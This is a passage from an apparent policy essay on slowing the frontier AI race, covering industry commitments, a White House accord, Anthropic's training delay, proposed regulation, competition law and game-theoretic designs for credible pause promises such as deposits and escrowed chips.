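*From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Sam Altman agreed and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk also backed Amodei, and Hassabis connected the essay with his own proposal for an industry standards body. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

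On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it morally binding, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

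Anthropic then slowed down a little on its own. On 30 November, Amodei announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and its protection against theft. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). A few hours after his announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

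The delay was a real sacrifice, and Anthropic made it without waiting for its rivals, but it is far from leaving the race. Smaller research projects continued, and Anthropic released two new models in November. As Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. The best evidence that Anthropic postponed something is its October prospectus, where it told investors of a delay of more than a month and where a false statement carries legal risk.

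Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning the essay came out. Index funds were due to buy the shares that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought, but there is no sign that they punished the company for restraint.

| Step | What the company promised | Who can hold it to this |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | To stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, and help it | OpenAI judges for itself |
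| Davos remarks, January 2026 | Nothing | Nobody |
| Anthropic and OpenAI on evaluators, September | To give outsiders employee-like access | The evaluators can report what they find |
| White House accord, September | Controls, audits and board oversight | Voluntary |
| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, November | To postpone one training run and try out a waiting period | Anthropic decides when both end |

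None of these steps legally obliges a developer to slow down.

### Letting rivals see a stop

Outside evaluators could raise the detection rate, which makes it safer to stop first. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, though, faster detection can also undermine an agreed date if firms hardly trust each other. Companies are also reluctant to show outsiders their trade secrets. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi welcomes the commitments on evaluators but says companies have not given them the full access of an employee, partly for this reason. Evaluators may also lack independence. Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, and an evaluator with that much to lose may hesitate to report its client.

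The secrecy problem seems easier to solve if the aim is only to verify a pause. An evaluator can check whether a large training run has started without learning how it works. A regulator or a shared industry fund, rather than the company being inspected, could pay the evaluators. Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that a player that sees its rival about to win has less reason to sprint.

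### One rule for every company

A law that applied to every frontier developer would remove much of the reputational harm of quitting, because no company would have to quit first. If an exit cost of 100 came entirely from lost standing, removing it would shorten the average war of attrition from 20 years to five. A law could also make every developer stop on the same day.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a stop or pause "infeasible and undesirable" but asks for legislation to slow development. Companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and a regulator could extend the wait. The regulator could also block the training or release of models that didn't meet safety standards (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱*, 2026). Amodei would also keep existing liability law but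 doesn't think liability is enough.

Competition law is an obstacle mainly if companies try to coordinate by themselves, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products looks like a cartel. Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should regulate itself at all, and notes that Amodei's own company is currently winning the race. Both objections support having a public regulator set the pace, since companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other.

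Critics also say regulation would protect the leaders. The American Conservative argues that only rich, established companies could afford to comply. One reply is to exempt small companies. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic's June proposal covers only developers that train models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. However, Anthropic expects dangerous models to need less computing power over time and wants to move to thresholds based on capability, which might eventually cover smaller firms.

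The effect on competition also depends on what the rule limits. If it stopped all development, it would preserve the leader's advantage. If it restrained only models that advanced the frontier, companies behind the leader could keep developing theirs until they caught up, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium. A leader that cared only about protecting its lead would have little reason to want the second kind of rule.

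Rivals abroad are a more serious problem, because an American law wouldn't slow Chinese developers. Amodei proposes to keep restricting China's access to chips while seeking cooperation on safety, and the American and Chinese governments have taken steps to set up a hotline for reporting incidents. How much this helps depends on the size of the American lead. If the lead is six months and Chinese developers don't slow down at all, two or three waits of 60 to 90 days would use it up. But some of China's progress probably comes from following American work, and if so, the lead would last longer.

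### Promises that a rival could believe

Until there is a law, each developer has to judge whether its rivals' promises are sincere. Patell and Guest examine a similar problem between states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they compare four kinds of costly signal.

A promiser ties its hands by arranging to lose something if it breaks the promise, for example by making the promise publicly. A sunk cost falls on the promiser immediately and an instalment cost falls later, whether or not it keeps the promise. A reducible cost also falls at the start, but the promiser can recover it by keeping the promise, as with a deposit.

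Sunk and instalment costs are poor evidence of restraint because they don't make breaking the promise any less attractive. A state that meant to dominate its rivals would gladly bear them to avoid being attacked before it was ready. Anthropic's six-week delay has the same weakness. The company has lost the time whether it races or holds back from January onward, and a developer that only wanted to look careful might accept the same delay.

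Both developers could put down a deposit that they would forfeit by going on. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma over a prize of 100, each developer gained 40 by going on, whatever the other did, so a deposit of more than 40 would make stopping the better choice for each. If the custodian holding the deposits had only a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat, each deposit would have to exceed 80. Both developers have to make one, because if only one did, it would stop and the other would win the prize.

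The deposit must also grow with the prize. If winning were worth 1,000, the deposit would have to exceed 490 even with perfect detection. In a version of this that Patell and Guest call the power shift problem, a sum that looks enormous today may seem trivial to whoever controls very powerful AI. They also warn that intentions can change. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but whether it would stop depends on who is running the company and what they believe by then.

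Spending on the race tends to signal that a developer intends to keep racing, much as mobilising troops signals a willingness to fight. A developer is more likely to build a data centre if it expects to gain from racing, and once it has paid for the centre, each further year of racing costs it less. So if a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts offers to pause, its rivals have some reason to doubt the offer. The signal is ambiguous, though, because the company can also use the same chips to serve customers.

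Those chips could also serve as the deposit. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep a large number of AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. The hosts could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its word. Two developers could similarly put chips in a data centre run by a neutral company, which would cut off either one if evaluators reported a forbidden training run. Chips can stay there indefinitely because their owner can keep using them, whereas a cash deposit has to be returned at some point, and a developer could wait until then to start racing again.
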